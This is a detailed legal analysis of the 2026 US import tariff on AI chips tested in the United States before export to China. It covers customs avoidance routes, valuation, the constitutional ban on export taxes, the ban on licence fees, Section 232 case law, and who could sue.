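### Can an exporter avoid the duty or get it back?

The tariff would raise almost no money this way if the White House had not banned drawback, the refund of duty on re-exported goods. An importer that re-exports unused goods can normally reclaim 99% of the duty, and US customs law does not count testing as use. Without the ban, a company that sent a tested H200 on to China would get back $4,950 of its $5,000 duty.

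Companies might also try to avoid the tariff by using a foreign trade zone, a secured site on American soil that customs law treats as outside the country's customs territory. They can bring goods into a zone and ship them abroad again without paying duty. The proclamation requires covered chips to enter a zone with "privileged foreign status", which fixes their tariff classification on arrival. This prevents a company from avoiding the 25% tariff by turning the chips into a product with a different classification inside the zone before bringing it into the American market. Companies still owe no duty under the proclamation on chips they ship from the zone to another country, because the duty is due only on entry for consumption.

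For chips bound for China, the BIS licensing rule requires the laboratory to do its testing in the "customs territory of the United States", which, read strictly, excludes a foreign trade zone.

Even so, the wording seems to leave a gap, because it applies to the testing and the laboratory needs only a sample. A company might put all 1,000 modules in a zone, enter only the 20 the laboratory chose and export the other 980 directly. It would then owe $100,000 instead of $5 million. A bonded warehouse, where importers can store goods before paying duty, raises a similar problem, because the tariff applies to goods withdrawn "for consumption" and not to goods withdrawn for export. BIS could refuse a licence to any company that proposed either arrangement. Nvidia expects to owe the tariff on its H200s, so it does not appear to be planning either.

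Temporary importation under bond is a more serious possibility. Under chapter 98 of the tariff schedule, an importer can bring in goods for certain purposes, including testing, without paying duty if it posts a bond and exports them within a fixed period, initially a year. U.S. Customs and Border Protection says goods subject to the new tariff remain eligible for chapter 98 on its usual terms, so the government has not expressly closed this route.

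The usual terms of a temporary bond may rule out its use anyway. They exclude goods imported "for sale", and a China-bound H200 is certainly part of a sale. The U.S. Customs Service, CBP's predecessor, noted in *HQ 227704* (2000), a ruling about imported transceivers, that this condition does not distinguish between sales to Americans and sales for export. An importer could argue that its chips already have a Chinese buyer when they arrive, so it is importing them for testing, not for sale. CBP does not appear to have published a ruling on that argument for AI chips.

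In-bond transit is a less promising way to avoid the tariff. The proclamation does not prohibit it, and it lets a carrier take foreign goods across the United States under customs control and out again without paying duty, because the goods are never entered for consumption. But goods in transit are supposed to keep moving to the port of exit, and these chips would have to stop at a laboratory to be unpacked and tested. BIS will not give the application case-by-case review without that test.

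Customs law alone would therefore leave exporters some room to dispute the tariff. They have a stronger reason to take the taxable route because BIS can refuse the licence, especially as a company that won a customs dispute over one shipment would still need its approval for the next.

### Which other tariffs apply

An H200 made in Taiwan owes only the 25% tariff. The ordinary duty on boards under 8473.30 is zero, and the proclamation exempts chips that owe the 25% from most of the additional tariffs Trump had introduced by January 2026. These include other Section 232 tariffs, such as those on aluminium or copper products, the "reciprocal" tariffs he announced for most countries in April 2025, and the duties on Canadian and Mexican goods that he linked to drug trafficking and border security.

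The rules for goods from some other countries are less clear. White & Case says an additional 40% tariff on Brazilian goods still applies on top of the 25%, but CBP's filing instructions exempt covered chips from it and from the additional tariff on Indian goods. Importers would be safer following CBP. For goods made in China, White & Case says a separate 10% duty remained payable, and the proclamation does not waive the older tariffs on Chinese goods under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Importers could therefore owe more than 25% on a board of Chinese origin. Selling a Taiwanese board to China does not trigger these extra tariffs, because they depend on where the goods come from.

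Several of these exemptions soon mattered less. The reciprocal tariffs and the additional duties on Brazil, India, Canada and Mexico were all imposed under a law on economic emergencies. By the end of April 2026, importers were claiming refunds of tariffs imposed under that law, according to the news items published with Walczyk's *Sec 232 Tariffs on Semiconductors & Their Derivatives Effective Jan 15, 2026*. In May the Court of International Trade ruled against another set of tariffs, imposed under Section 122 of the Trade Act, but it stopped their collection for only three importers, and the government appealed. Neither development removed the chip tariff, because it has a different legal basis.

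### Why a 25% tariff is not 25% of revenue

CBP charges the tariff on the customs value that the importer declares, which can differ from the price that the Chinese buyer pays. The government's share of revenue is therefore:

share of revenue = 25% × customs value ÷ price paid by the Chinese buyer

The table assumes that the buyer pays $20,000 for each chip and the seller bears the duty.

| Customs value | Duty | Share of the $20,000 price |
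|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $5,000 | 25% |
| $16,000 | $4,000 | 20% |
| $12,000 | $3,000 | 15% |
| $8,000 | $2,000 | 10% |

If a chip's customs value were $12,000, the 25% tariff would bring in 15% of the revenue from its sale, the same share that Trump settled for in August 2025.

An importer cannot simply choose a low value, because US law normally uses the price paid or payable for the goods when sold for export to the United States. For an H200 bound for China, it is unclear which sale counts. If Nvidia buys finished boards from a contractor in Asia and imports them itself, it could argue for the price it pays the contractor. That price would leave out Nvidia's profit, and customs law does not add the value of design work done in the United States, so it could be far below what the Chinese buyer pays. Using the sale to the Chinese buyer would give a value close to $20,000, but CBP would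 have to accept that a sale to a company in China counts as a sale for export to the United States. If it did not, and no other sale was suitable, it would have to value the chips by another method. CBP would also look closely at a low price between two companies in the same group. Its January message includes no special valuation rule for chips.

The tariff and a revenue fee also differ if the seller passes the cost on. Suppose Nvidia wants to keep $20,000 per chip. Under a 25% tariff on a customs value of $20,000, it could charge the buyer $25,000 and list the $5,000 duty separately, which keeps the duty out of the customs value. The government would get 20% of what the buyer paid. Under a fee of 25% of revenue, Nvidia would need to charge about $26,667, and the government would get about $6,667.

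A tariff can also take more than 25% of revenue, because the importer owes it whether or not the sale goes through. If all 1,000 modules entered the US at $20,000 each but the Chinese government let in only 600, the importer would still owe $5 million, or about 42% of its $12 million in revenue from China. A fee on revenue would not apply to the 400 undelivered modules. The risk of lost sales is real, since Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China by November 2026, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

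## Why was the government's share collected as an import tariff and not as an export fee?

Lawyers and reporters have inferred, on fairly good evidence, that officials chose an import tariff to get around two legal bans. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the statute behind the chip controls forbids fees for licence applications. An import tariff is, at least in form, neither an export tax nor a licence application fee. A fee on Nvidia's revenue from China would have been simpler, since the tariff depends on routing the chips through an American laboratory, but it would have run into both bans. The White House said openly that it would collect the 25% as a tariff, but officials do not appear to have said publicly that they chose this form to avoid the bans.

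### The constitutional ban on export taxes

The Export Clause, in Article I, Section 9 of the Constitution, forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". It was one of the compromises of the founding, when southern states feared that northern states would use Congress to tax southern exports. The Supreme Court has rarely interpreted the clause, but it did so twice in the 1990s and read it strictly both times.

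*United States v. International Business Machines Corp* (1996) concerned a federal tax on insurance premiums paid to foreign insurers. IBM shipped American-made products to its subsidiaries abroad, which often insured the cargo with foreign companies, and the tax authorities billed IBM for 1975 to 1984. The tax did not single out exports, and the government argued that the Export Clause should allow any tax that treats exports like other goods. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to two. Under its ruling, even a general tax is unconstitutional if it falls on goods in export transit.

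Congress can still put an ordinary tax on goods before they enter the export process, as long as the tax also applies to similar goods. But the Court also quoted *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), which described the clause as forbidding duties on goods "by reason or because of their exportation or intended exportation". On that reading, a tax aimed at exports is unconstitutional even if the government collects it before the export process begins. The table shows how the Court applied these rules in the main earlier cases.

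| Case | What the government charged for | Did the Court allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Pace v. Burgess* (1876) | Fixed-price stamps on packages of tobacco for export | Yes: the charge paid for an anti-fraud scheme and did not vary with value |
| *Fairbank v. United States* (1901) | Bills of lading (shipping documents) for exports | No: in effect a tax on the goods |
| *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904) | Making "filled cheese" under an export contract | Yes: all such cheese bore the same tax |
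| *United States v. Hvoslef* (1915) | Chartering ships to carry exports | No: in substance a tax on exporting |
| *Thames & Mersey v. United States* (1915) | Marine insurance for export cargo | No: exporters need insurance for the voyage |
| *Peck v. Lowe* (1918) | An exporter's net income | Yes: a general tax, not one on exporting |
| *Spalding v. Edwards* (1923) | Baseball equipment sold for export | No: the sale took place as the goods reached the export carrier |

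The government can sometimes defend a charge on exports as a user fee, a payment for a service, but this is hard because the fee has to "fairly match" the exporter's use of the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp* (1998), a shoe company objected to paying a charge for the upkeep of harbours on its exports. Exporters, importers and domestic shippers all had to pay 0.125% of the value of their cargo. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the company, because the value of a cargo is a poor guide to how much an exporter uses a harbour. A ship's size, its time in port and its need for dredging matter more.

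At 0.125% of value, the harbour charge would come to $25 on a $20,000 chip, whereas the 25% tariff comes to $5,000. The U.S. Supreme Court would not accept that percentage of value as a harbour fee, so a percentage 200 times as high is unlikely to pass as a licensing fee. The government also could not have relied on the name it gave the charge. Congress had called the harbour charge a tax, but the Court did not treat that as decisive, and quoted its own 1876 rule that "we must regard things rather than names".

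### The statutory ban on licence fees

BIS issues export licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has its own ban on fees. Under 50 U.S.C. 4815(c), "No fee may be charged in connection with" the "submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for a licence or "other authorization", or of other requests under the export control regulations (U.S. Code, 2023).

This ban on licence fees is stricter than the Export Clause in one way, because it makes no exception for a fee that only covers the government's costs. TechTarget reported in August 2025 that the United States allows fees for permitting and other costs of exporting. That is consistent with the Export Clause, but BIS cannot charge even a modest handling fee for a chip licence.

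The ban on licence fees also applies to goods shipped from outside the United States. The same section of the U.S. Code covers licences for shipments between foreign countries, so a fee for a licence to send chips directly from Taiwan to China is as unlawful as a fee for a licence to send them from California.

It is less certain how far the ban extends. The law does not define a "fee". Submission, processing and consideration all come before BIS reaches a decision, so a government lawyer could argue that a later payment on each sale has no connection with any of them. That reading would be strained if BIS granted the licence only because the company had agreed to pay, but nobody can be sure how a court would rule. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, a March 2026 analysis by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, found no judicial decision interpreting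 the ban.

### Why the 15% deal was vulnerable

The August 2025 arrangement for the H20 seemed hard to defend under both bans. The government wanted a percentage of revenue, which is hard to present as a user fee, and Trump had said he asked for it in return for approving the sales. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, called it an export tax in effect and noted that neither the companies nor the administration used that term. Ilya Somin, a law professor writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought it was probably unconstitutional but doubted that anyone would challenge it soon. Tax Notes' *The Nvidia Deal and Taxing Exports*, a podcast for tax specialists, referred listeners to an article, "Almost Certainly Unconstitutional — Not That It Matters", with much the same message.

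Officials offered little legal defence. Bessent argued that these chips raised no national security concerns that called for export controls, according to Fortune (2025). This might explain why the government was willing to license them, but not what entitled it to a 15% share. Five days after Trump confirmed the deal, Fortune (2025) reported that the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details.

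The constitutional objection might not apply to every H20. Nvidia's contractors make the chip in Taiwan, and one shipped directly from there to China is arguably not "exported from any State". The Cato Institute made this point in its criticism of the deal, but added that the statutory ban on licence fees would apply anyway.

Clark Packard, a trade researcher at the same institute, suggested another way around the Export Clause in an interview with Reason (2025). The clause restrains Congress, and here the president was levying the charge. But Packard thought this raised a more basic problem, the separation of powers. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, so the president would need a statute to levy the charge even if the Export Clause did not restrain him.

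Vivian Dong, a former litigator and now programs director at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, developed this objection in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026). Dong cites *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court read a general law on agency charges as allowing only fees based on the cost of a specific service. A 15% share of sales is unrelated to what it costs BIS to review an application. Dong argues that the share was a tax that Congress had not authorised.

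### What changes when the charge is a tariff

With a tariff, the government can point to differences from an export fee in timing, payer and legal basis. The duty falls due when the chips enter the United States rather than when they leave. The importer owes it to CBP, and the licence applicant owes BIS nothing. Congress has also passed a law that allows duties on imports.

That law, Section 232, was a safer choice than the emergency powers Trump had used for many of his other tariffs. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that Section 232 lets the president impose monetary charges on imports. On 20 February 2026, five weeks after the chip tariff took effect, the Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency law does not authorise tariffs, so a chip tariff under that law would have lost its legal basis that day. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court contrasted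 the two laws and described Section 232 as one that does authorise duties. Whether Section 232 covers goods that are only passing through the United States is a separate dispute.

Relying on a statute also leaves Packard's argument that the Export Clause does not bind the president of little help to the government. Under a statute, the president uses power that Congress delegated, and Congress cannot delegate a power to tax exports because it has none.

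Bringing the chips into the United States adds a legal risk. An H20 shipped from Taiwan to China probably fell entirely outside the Export Clause, but an H200 that goes through an American laboratory leaves for China from an American state, which Dong thinks makes the constitutional argument stronger. If the Export Clause had been the government's only concern, shipping directly from Taiwan would have been safer. The tariff probably helped more by giving the government a statute to collect money under and some distance from the ban on licence fees.

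### What officials said, and what others inferred

According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House explained after Trump's December announcement that the chips would have a "security review" in the United States and that the government would collect the 25% as a tariff when they arrived from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Trump approves Nvidia H200 exports to China, with 25% fee attached* described the same plan that month. So the government had linked the tariff to the Chinese sales before it issued either of the January documents. Trump linked them again in a remark that Dong quotes, saying "we're allowing them to do it" and then that the United States was getting 25% of the chips' dollar value.

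The formal documents do not make this link. The proclamation gives only national security reasons for the tariff, and BIS justified the testing as a check on the chips' specifications.

The claim that officials chose a tariff because of the Constitution comes from the press. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were considering legal structures that would avoid the appearance of an export tax. Asianet Newsable relayed the story, as did the German technology site heise, whose *AI Chips for China* added the interpretation that the government had to disguise an export tax as an import duty. If the Journal was right, its report is the most direct evidence of motive, but it describes private deliberations and is not a statement by a named official.

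Others inferred the tariff's purpose from its effect. White & Case observed that mandatory testing in the United States would trigger the tariff, which fits Trump's stated aim of a 25% fee on the sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) goes further and treats the tariff as the reason for routing the chips through the United States. News coverage of the signing mostly assumed the connection. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would in practice have to pay before it could sell in China, and Transport Topics' *Trump Backs Nvidia Deal With China, Adds Chip Tariff* called the tariff a condition for allowing the sales.

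The inference about purpose seems sound, given the order of events and how closely the tariff fits the two approved chips. It is less certain which legal problem worried officials most, or whether they just wanted a charge that CBP could enforce.

### The case that it is still an export tax

Dong argues that the separation between the tariff and the licence is "formal, not functional". The government now collects the money at customs instead of through licensing, but the company is still paying for permission to sell to China. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, takes a similar view. *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* (Shilov, 2026) reported on 3 December that Meeks had said of the arrangement, "They were trying to do something illegal". Meeks also questioned Nvidia's part in developing the new export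 rules. The senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees opened an investigation into the administration's recent dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*, after Jensen Huang resigned as the company's chief executive.

The legal version of this argument is that if the import is only a step in the export, a duty on it may be a duty on goods already being exported. The chips would not enter the United States if BIS did not require testing there. In the 1915 insurance case, the government had taxed a policy and not the cargo, and the Supreme Court struck down the tax because insuring the voyage was an integral part of exporting. Under the January rule, an exporter that wants case-by-case review cannot skip the American laboratory, just as a shipper in 1915 could not sensibly skip insurance.

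The exemptions strengthen the case that the tariff is a tax on exports. An importer pays nothing on an H200 board for a large new American data centre but 25% on an identical board for Shanghai. That charge is hard to describe as anything but a tax on the board because of its "intended exportation", and on the *Turpin* reading such a tax is unconstitutional at whatever point CBP collects it.

The ban on drawback is weaker evidence that the tariff is an export tax than it looks. The ban ensures that exporters bear the full cost, but the Export Clause, which forbids taxes on exports, does not require the government to refund earlier taxes when goods are exported. Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs, which nobody considers export taxes, also rule out drawback.

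Defending the tariff as a user fee looks hopeless, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration does not appear to have tried. The tariff is a percentage of the chips' value, like the harbour charge. The exporter also already pays a private laboratory for the testing, so it is hard to say what service the government would be charging for.

### The case that it is an import duty

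The closest precedent, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's 2008 decision in *Nufarm America's, Inc. v. United States*, favours the government. Nufarm imported chemicals from Australia and the Netherlands under a temporary bond, which deferred the duty, then made them into herbicides and exported those to Canada. Under the North American trade agreement, the government would waive the duty on goods bound for Canada only to the extent that Canada charged its own, and Canada charged none. Nufarm therefore had to pay, within 60 days of exporting, a duty that it would have avoided by exporting to most other countries.

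Nufarm called this an export tax. The court disagreed because the liability arose when the chemicals entered the country, even though it was calculated and paid later. On timing, the chip tariff is an easier case than *Nufarm*, since the importer owes it on entry and must pay within days, before the chips leave for China and even if they never do. The decision also matters because a challenge would probably be heard by the Court of International Trade, which handles tariff disputes and whose decisions are appealed to the Federal Circuit.

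But not all of the reasons Nufarm lost apply to chips. In *Nufarm Ams., Inc. v. United States* (2007), the U.S. Court of International Trade, which heard the case first, wrote that the initial issue was "whether the duty is placed on all imports alike". The duty on Nufarm's chemicals was, because they bore the ordinary rate for their tariff number and Nufarm could have paid it at the start like any other importer. The chip tariff has no such ordinary rate, because whether the importer owes 25% or nothing depends on how the buyer uses the chip.

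Another difference is that the herbicide did not exist when the chemicals arrived, as the Department of Justice stressed in *Nufarm America's Inc. v. United States*, an October 2008 brief asking the Supreme Court not to hear an appeal. The department argued that the duty could not have fallen on goods in the export process, because Nufarm had yet to make them. An H200, by contrast, arrives finished and leaves unchanged, apart from any tests on the sample.

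The Department of Justice also argued from the baseball case that the export process starts when the seller delivers the goods to the carrier that will take them abroad. When the chips enter the United States, nobody has yet handed them to the airline that will fly them to China, and the owner could still sell them to an American buyer. The argument would therefore help the government against the objection that it is taxing goods in export transit, but not against the objection that it is taxing them because they are meant for export.

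The Congressional Research Service suggests the government could also reply that the chips subject to the tariff are not exactly the same as the chips exported to China. Some chips imported for American use could owe the duty, such as those for an established company's smaller data centres, while chips made in the United States and sent to China would not. A court might give this some weight, though it appears that no such American-made chips exist at present, because TSMC makes both of the named chips in Taiwan.

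The remaining question is whether Taiwanese chips count as "exported from any State." The government could argue that the clause protects only American goods, and that a few days in a laboratory do not make a chip American. The wording does not obviously support this, because it refers to where goods are exported from, not where they were made. Dong reads the narrower cases as depending on whether goods leave from American soil, as the H200s do. In 1996 the Court also refused to limit the clause to the concerns that had inspired it.

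Government lawyers would also weaken the case for the tariff if they told a court that the chips were merely passing through. CBP can charge the tariff only because the importer enters the chips "for consumption" in the United States, and a challenger could reply that goods in transit owe no duty.

These cases leave the constitutional question open, and the Congressional Research Service takes the same view. A challenger would probably lose under *Nufarm* if it relied on timing alone, but would have a better chance if it relied on the exemptions, because none of these cases upheld a duty that rises from zero to 25% when the goods are meant for a foreign buyer.

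### Does the tariff avoid the ban on licence fees?

The separation between the tariff and the licence matters more under the Export Control Reform Act. The tariff does not apply in the way a true licence fee would. An importer owes it even if BIS refuses the licence. An importer also owes it on a covered chip that goes through the United States to Germany, although that chip normally needs no licence. An H200 NVL or an H100 bound for China needs a licence, but on its published specifications it is not subject to the tariff.

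The counterargument is that the phrase "in connection with" is broad. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it may stop the government from using any other statute, including Section 232, to charge for an export licence. The tariff and the licensing rule took effect on the same day, and the tariff appears to implement a deal that tied permission to export to payment. An exporter of the chip that Trump offered to China has no practical way to use its licence unless somebody pays the duty.

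### Who could ask a court to decide

An importer that has paid the tariff has the clearest claim against it, but little reason to sue. It can seek a refund in the Court of International Trade, as the shoe company did with the harbour charge. About 4,000 similar claims were pending there when the U.S. Supreme Court decided that case. But Nvidia and AMD need BIS's approval for their sales, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the government might refuse the licences if a court took away its 25% share.

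Dong lists many others who might have standing, the legal right to sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, AI companies that compete with the Chinese buyers, and American customers whose orders are delayed. But striking down the tariff might not remedy the harm to most of them. The sales to China harm them, and BIS did not make payment a condition in its rule, so a ruling against the tariff alone could leave those sales in place and make them cheaper. Dong replies that Trump's statements suggest the government would not have granted the licences without the money.

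States such as California could avoid this difficulty, because the charge itself may harm them. If Nvidia bears the tariff, its taxable profit falls, and so does the state's revenue. Chinese buyers who pay more for their chips could make a similar claim, though Dong thinks they would rather pay than sue.

A claim under the ban on licence fees would face another obstacle because the Export Control Reform Act shields BIS from ordinary judicial review. Dong argues that courts can still intervene when an agency violates a clear and specific prohibition. The plaintiffs in two earlier, unsuccessful challenges to BIS's authority did not identify such a prohibition, but the fee ban may be specific enough for a challenge to succeed.

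In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in a Delaware state court, arguing that the law forbids the government from demanding payments in connection with an export licence. They asked for access to Nvidia's records, not for an end to the arrangement. Congress could settle the statutory question by amending either law. A House bill, H.R. 6875, would instead bar licences for certain chips to China unless Congress approved each one by joint resolution.

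## Does national security trade law support a tariff on chips that leave the country?

The government could probably defend the chip tariff under Section 232, because courts have given presidents wide discretion under that law. But the tariff fits the law's purpose poorly. Congress wrote Section 232 to address dangers from imports, and the chips bound for China enter the country only because a US agency requires it, then leave. No court appears to have ruled on whether the law covers a tariff on such goods.

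### What Section 232 requires

Section 232 requires a finding that the quantity or circumstances of imports threaten national security, followed by action to "adjust the imports" so that they no longer threaten it. The U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* gives the president 15 days to put the chosen action into effect and 30 days to send Congress written reasons.

Section 232 sets no maximum rate or expiry date for tariffs, as the law firm Willkie notes in a comparison of tariff powers. Section 122 of the Trade Act limits tariffs to 15% and 150 days. Section 232 lists factors for the president to weigh, including defence needs, the capacity of domestic industry, and the "quantities, availabilities, character, and use" of imports. The list mentions government revenue once, as something that might fall if excessive imports displaced American products. Almost any tariff raises money, but doing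 so is not one of the law's stated aims.

Lutnick made the required finding and Trump acted on it in time, so the dispute is over whether this duty does anything to address the threat Lutnick found.

### How well the duty fits the finding

Lutnick found more narrowly that imports of AI chips are a threat when they do not help build the American technology supply chain. In the White House proclamation, Trump predicted that the duty would address this by "incentivizing the development of domestic manufacturing", reducing reliance on certain imported chips and promoting research. The table shows the duty on several kinds of import and how each affects American dependence.

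| Import | Does it add to US reliance on foreign chips? | Duty under the proclamation |
|---|---|---|
| H200s for a new 150-megawatt US data centre | Yes | None |
| Taiwanese B200s for any US data centre | Yes | None |
| Foreign chips for missile guidance | Yes | None |
| H200s for a large bank's 20-megawatt data centre | Yes | 25% |
| H200s tested in the US and sent to Shanghai | No | 25% |
| H200s built into servers in Texas for a German buyer | No | 25% |

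Governments ordinarily impose a protective tariff so that domestic buyers will use less of an import, and only the bank's chips fit that purpose. The chips for Shanghai do not make the United States more dependent on Taiwan, because no American relies on them. If TSMC stopped supplying them, Chinese data centres would run short of chips.

The tariff seems to give companies only a weak incentive to make these chips in the United States. A chip made in Arizona and sold to China would not owe the duty, and the Congressional Research Service lists this incentive among the arguments that supporters might make. But a new production line takes years to set up, and few companies would build one to make an ageing chip for a market that BIS has capped.

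A harder problem for the government is that it causes the imports it is taxing. If imports for testing threatened national security, BIS could have prevented them by letting the laboratory test the chips in Taipei. Critics could say that the government is, in the Congressional Research Service's phrase, "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". The analysis also notes that Trump announced the first version of the arrangement in August 2025, four months before Lutnick delivered the report that is supposed to justify it.

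The tariff also does not address most of the problem. Aranoff, Chinoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Month in Semiconductor Policy*, single out chipmaking machines, which owe no duty under the proclamation even though American companies rely heavily on foreign suppliers for them. Such gaps don't by themselves make the tariff unlawful, because a president may start small, but they make it harder to explain why the government started with chips that were leaving the country.

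### The government's best answer

A government lawyer would probably begin with the word "circumstances", which Congress added to the law in 1958 so that a president could respond to more than the volume of imports. One congressman said at the time that it covered "their use, their availability, their character". On this reading, Congress allowed a duty that depends on what happens to a chip after it arrives.

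There is also an economic case for a duty on chips that leave the country. If accelerators are scarce and a seller owes 25% on a sale to Shanghai but nothing on a sale to Texas, it earns more from the Texan customer at the same price. The duty therefore encourages sellers to supply American buyers first. Trump came close to making this argument when he wrote that his measures would use imported chips where they speed up AI innovation in the United States. The argument is weaker because BIS had already forbidden sales to China that delay American orders. The duty also doesn't apply to H200s shipped directly from Taiwan to Germany, which reduce the supply available to Americans just as much.

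The government could also defend the tariff as part of a larger "plan of action", which is how the proclamation describes it. The day after the signing, the United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal under which, according to Aranoff and colleagues, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States. If a court judged the whole plan, the tariff would not need to achieve much by itself. There is also precedent for moving slowly, since an investigation of car imports in Trump's first term led at first only to negotiations, and the tariffs came years later. But the pressure on Taiwan came from the threat of broad future tariffs, and a duty that spares nearly all of TSMC's American customers adds little to that pressure.

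### What courts have allowed

The main precedent is *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976). President Gerald Ford had raised the fees on imported oil after the Treasury Secretary, who then ran Section 232 investigations, reported that imports supplied well over a third of American consumption. Eight states, ten utility companies and a congressman sued, and the court of appeals agreed with them that Section 232 allowed only direct controls such as quotas.

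The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that Congress had let the president choose the method, and that a quota might be useless if the threat came from the circumstances of imports rather than their quantity. A fee has an "initial and direct impact on imports" because it raises their price. But the Court called its holding limited and warned that it was not approving every action with "even a remote impact on imports".

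The chip tariff meets that test on its face, since it is a charge on imports. A challenger would have to argue that its real effect is on exports, and could cite a 1980 case. President Jimmy Carter had used Section 232 to impose a fee on imported oil to reduce gasoline use. The fee was designed so that refiners would pass it on as ten cents a gallon on all gasoline, including fuel made from American oil. The Christian Science Monitor's *Carter-oil import fee blocked by federal judge* (1980) reported that Judge Aubrey Robinson declared the fee unlawful two days before it was due to start. Robinson found its effect on imports too indirect for Section 232 in *Independent Gasoline Marketers Council v. Duncan* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1980). Congress ended the programme by statute three weeks later.

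With both Carter's fee and the chip tariff, a president used an import law to pursue another goal. But Carter's fee raised the price of domestic fuel, whereas the chip tariff applies only to goods that cross the border. The decision on Carter's fee also comes from a trial court and does not bind the courts that would hear a chip case.

Those courts have been kinder to presidents. The Federal Circuit sided with the government in three disputes over Trump's first-term steel tariffs:

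- In *American Institute for International Steel v. United States* (2020), a trade group argued that Section 232 hands the president so much of Congress's power that it is unconstitutional. The court held that *Algonquin* had already rejected that argument.
- In *Transpacific Steel v. United States* (2021), an importer objected that Trump had doubled the tariff on Turkish steel to 50% after the statutory deadlines for acting had passed. The court ruled, by two votes to one, that a president who acts in time can adjust the plan later.
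- In *PrimeSource Building Products v. United States* (2023), the court applied the same reasoning to a late extension of the tariffs to products made of steel, such as nails.

The proclamation seems to draw on the last two decisions when it claims authority for a plan "with adjustments over time". Those decisions would greatly help Trump if he widened the tariff without a new investigation. They are less useful for the present duty, which he imposed well within the deadline. In both cases the later tariffs served the same purpose as the original ones, to get American steel mills running at a higher share of their capacity, whereas it is questionable whether the chip tariff serves its stated purpose at all.

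In *USP Holdings v. United States* (2022), the Federal Circuit refused to review whether the Commerce Secretary's finding of a threat was reasonable, because the finding is only a recommendation to the president. The court will overturn the president's own decision only for a clear misreading of the statute, a significant procedural violation or action outside the power that Congress delegated. Disputing Lutnick's figures would therefore not help an importer. It would do better to accept the finding and argue that charging for sales to China is not a way of adjusting imports.

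The Congressional Research Service suggests that judges may now defer less, because the Supreme Court decided in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts must interpret statutes for themselves. That could help a challenger dispute the meaning of "adjust", but it would help less in disputing whether a particular duty is needed, since Section 232 expressly leaves that to "the judgment of the President".

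### The 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. That law lets a president "regulate" importation in an emergency but never mentions tariffs or duties, and six of the nine justices held that the power to regulate does not include the power to tax.

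The government argued from *Algonquin* that if a president can charge fees under a power to "adjust" imports, he can also do so under a power to "regulate" them. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that Section 232 is worded differently. It lets the president take whatever action he considers necessary to adjust imports, and its opening subsection refers to an existing "duty". The Court also cited Section 232 as an example of Congress delegating tariff power with conditions, since the Commerce Department has to investigate first. Nobody in the case had challenged a Section 232 tariff, and the Court's reasoning gives no ground for striking down all of them.

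A challenger could still use parts of the ruling. The Court again described *Algonquin* as "limited" and declined to extend it to another statute, though it did not narrow Section 232 itself. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic importance. That doctrine would probably not help here, because a duty on two models of chip is very small compared with the emergency tariffs, which the government had claimed would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion. The other three reached the same result by ordinary reading of the text, which is the more promising approach here. Section 232 allows action to adjust imports "so that such imports will not threaten" security, and a challenger could ask how a tax on departing chips does that.

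### What lower courts have done since

No lower court appears to have narrowed the president's Section 232 powers since February. The known lawsuits are mostly about how officials apply the tariffs. In one, a screw importer objects that CBP charged the steel duty on the screws' full value rather than only on their steel, according to International Trade Insights' *Fastener importer disputes CBP's valuation methodology for Section 232 tariffs* (2026). In another, an importer wants refunds of Section 232 duties. In April, the Court of International Trade ordered CBP and BIS to give depositions in that case, according to International Trade Insights' *Section 232 exclusions*. A win for either company would not limit the president's power to impose the tariff.

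The trade court's May ruling against the Section 122 tariffs may be a better guide to how its judges would approach the chip tariff. Trump had used Section 122, which covers "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits, to impose a 10% tariff on most imports after losing in the Supreme Court. The three judges were divided, according to Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026), but at least two were willing to check whether the president's stated problem was the one Congress had named. However, the Federal Circuit temporarily stayed the judgment, according to Cooley's *Trade Court Rejects Section 122 Tariffs, Appeal Pending* (2026), and Section 232 gives the president more discretion.

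### Who could sue, and why Nvidia and AMD might not

Nobody appears to have sued to strike down the chip tariff as of early December 2026. A challenge would have to start in the Court of International Trade, because the proclamation changed the tariff schedule and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Learning Resources* that only the trade court hears challenges to such changes.

Nvidia and AMD could sue as importers, but winning could leave them worse off than losing. If Nvidia recovered the $5,000 duty on a $20,000 chip and BIS then refused its licences, the company would lose $15,000 in after-duty revenue on every further chip it could have sold. The government would not need to retaliate openly, since case-by-case review gives BIS many grounds for refusing a licence.

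The Section 122 case suggests that states would have trouble taking their place. The trade court found that most of the 24 states lacked standing because they had not paid the tariffs as importers, according to RegFollower, a regulatory news site. Washington had standing through its public university system. That route probably would not work for the chip tariff, because a public university could use the exemptions for research or the public sector and owe nothing. A state that relied on lost tax revenue, as Dong proposes, would have to persuade the court to accept a less direct injury.

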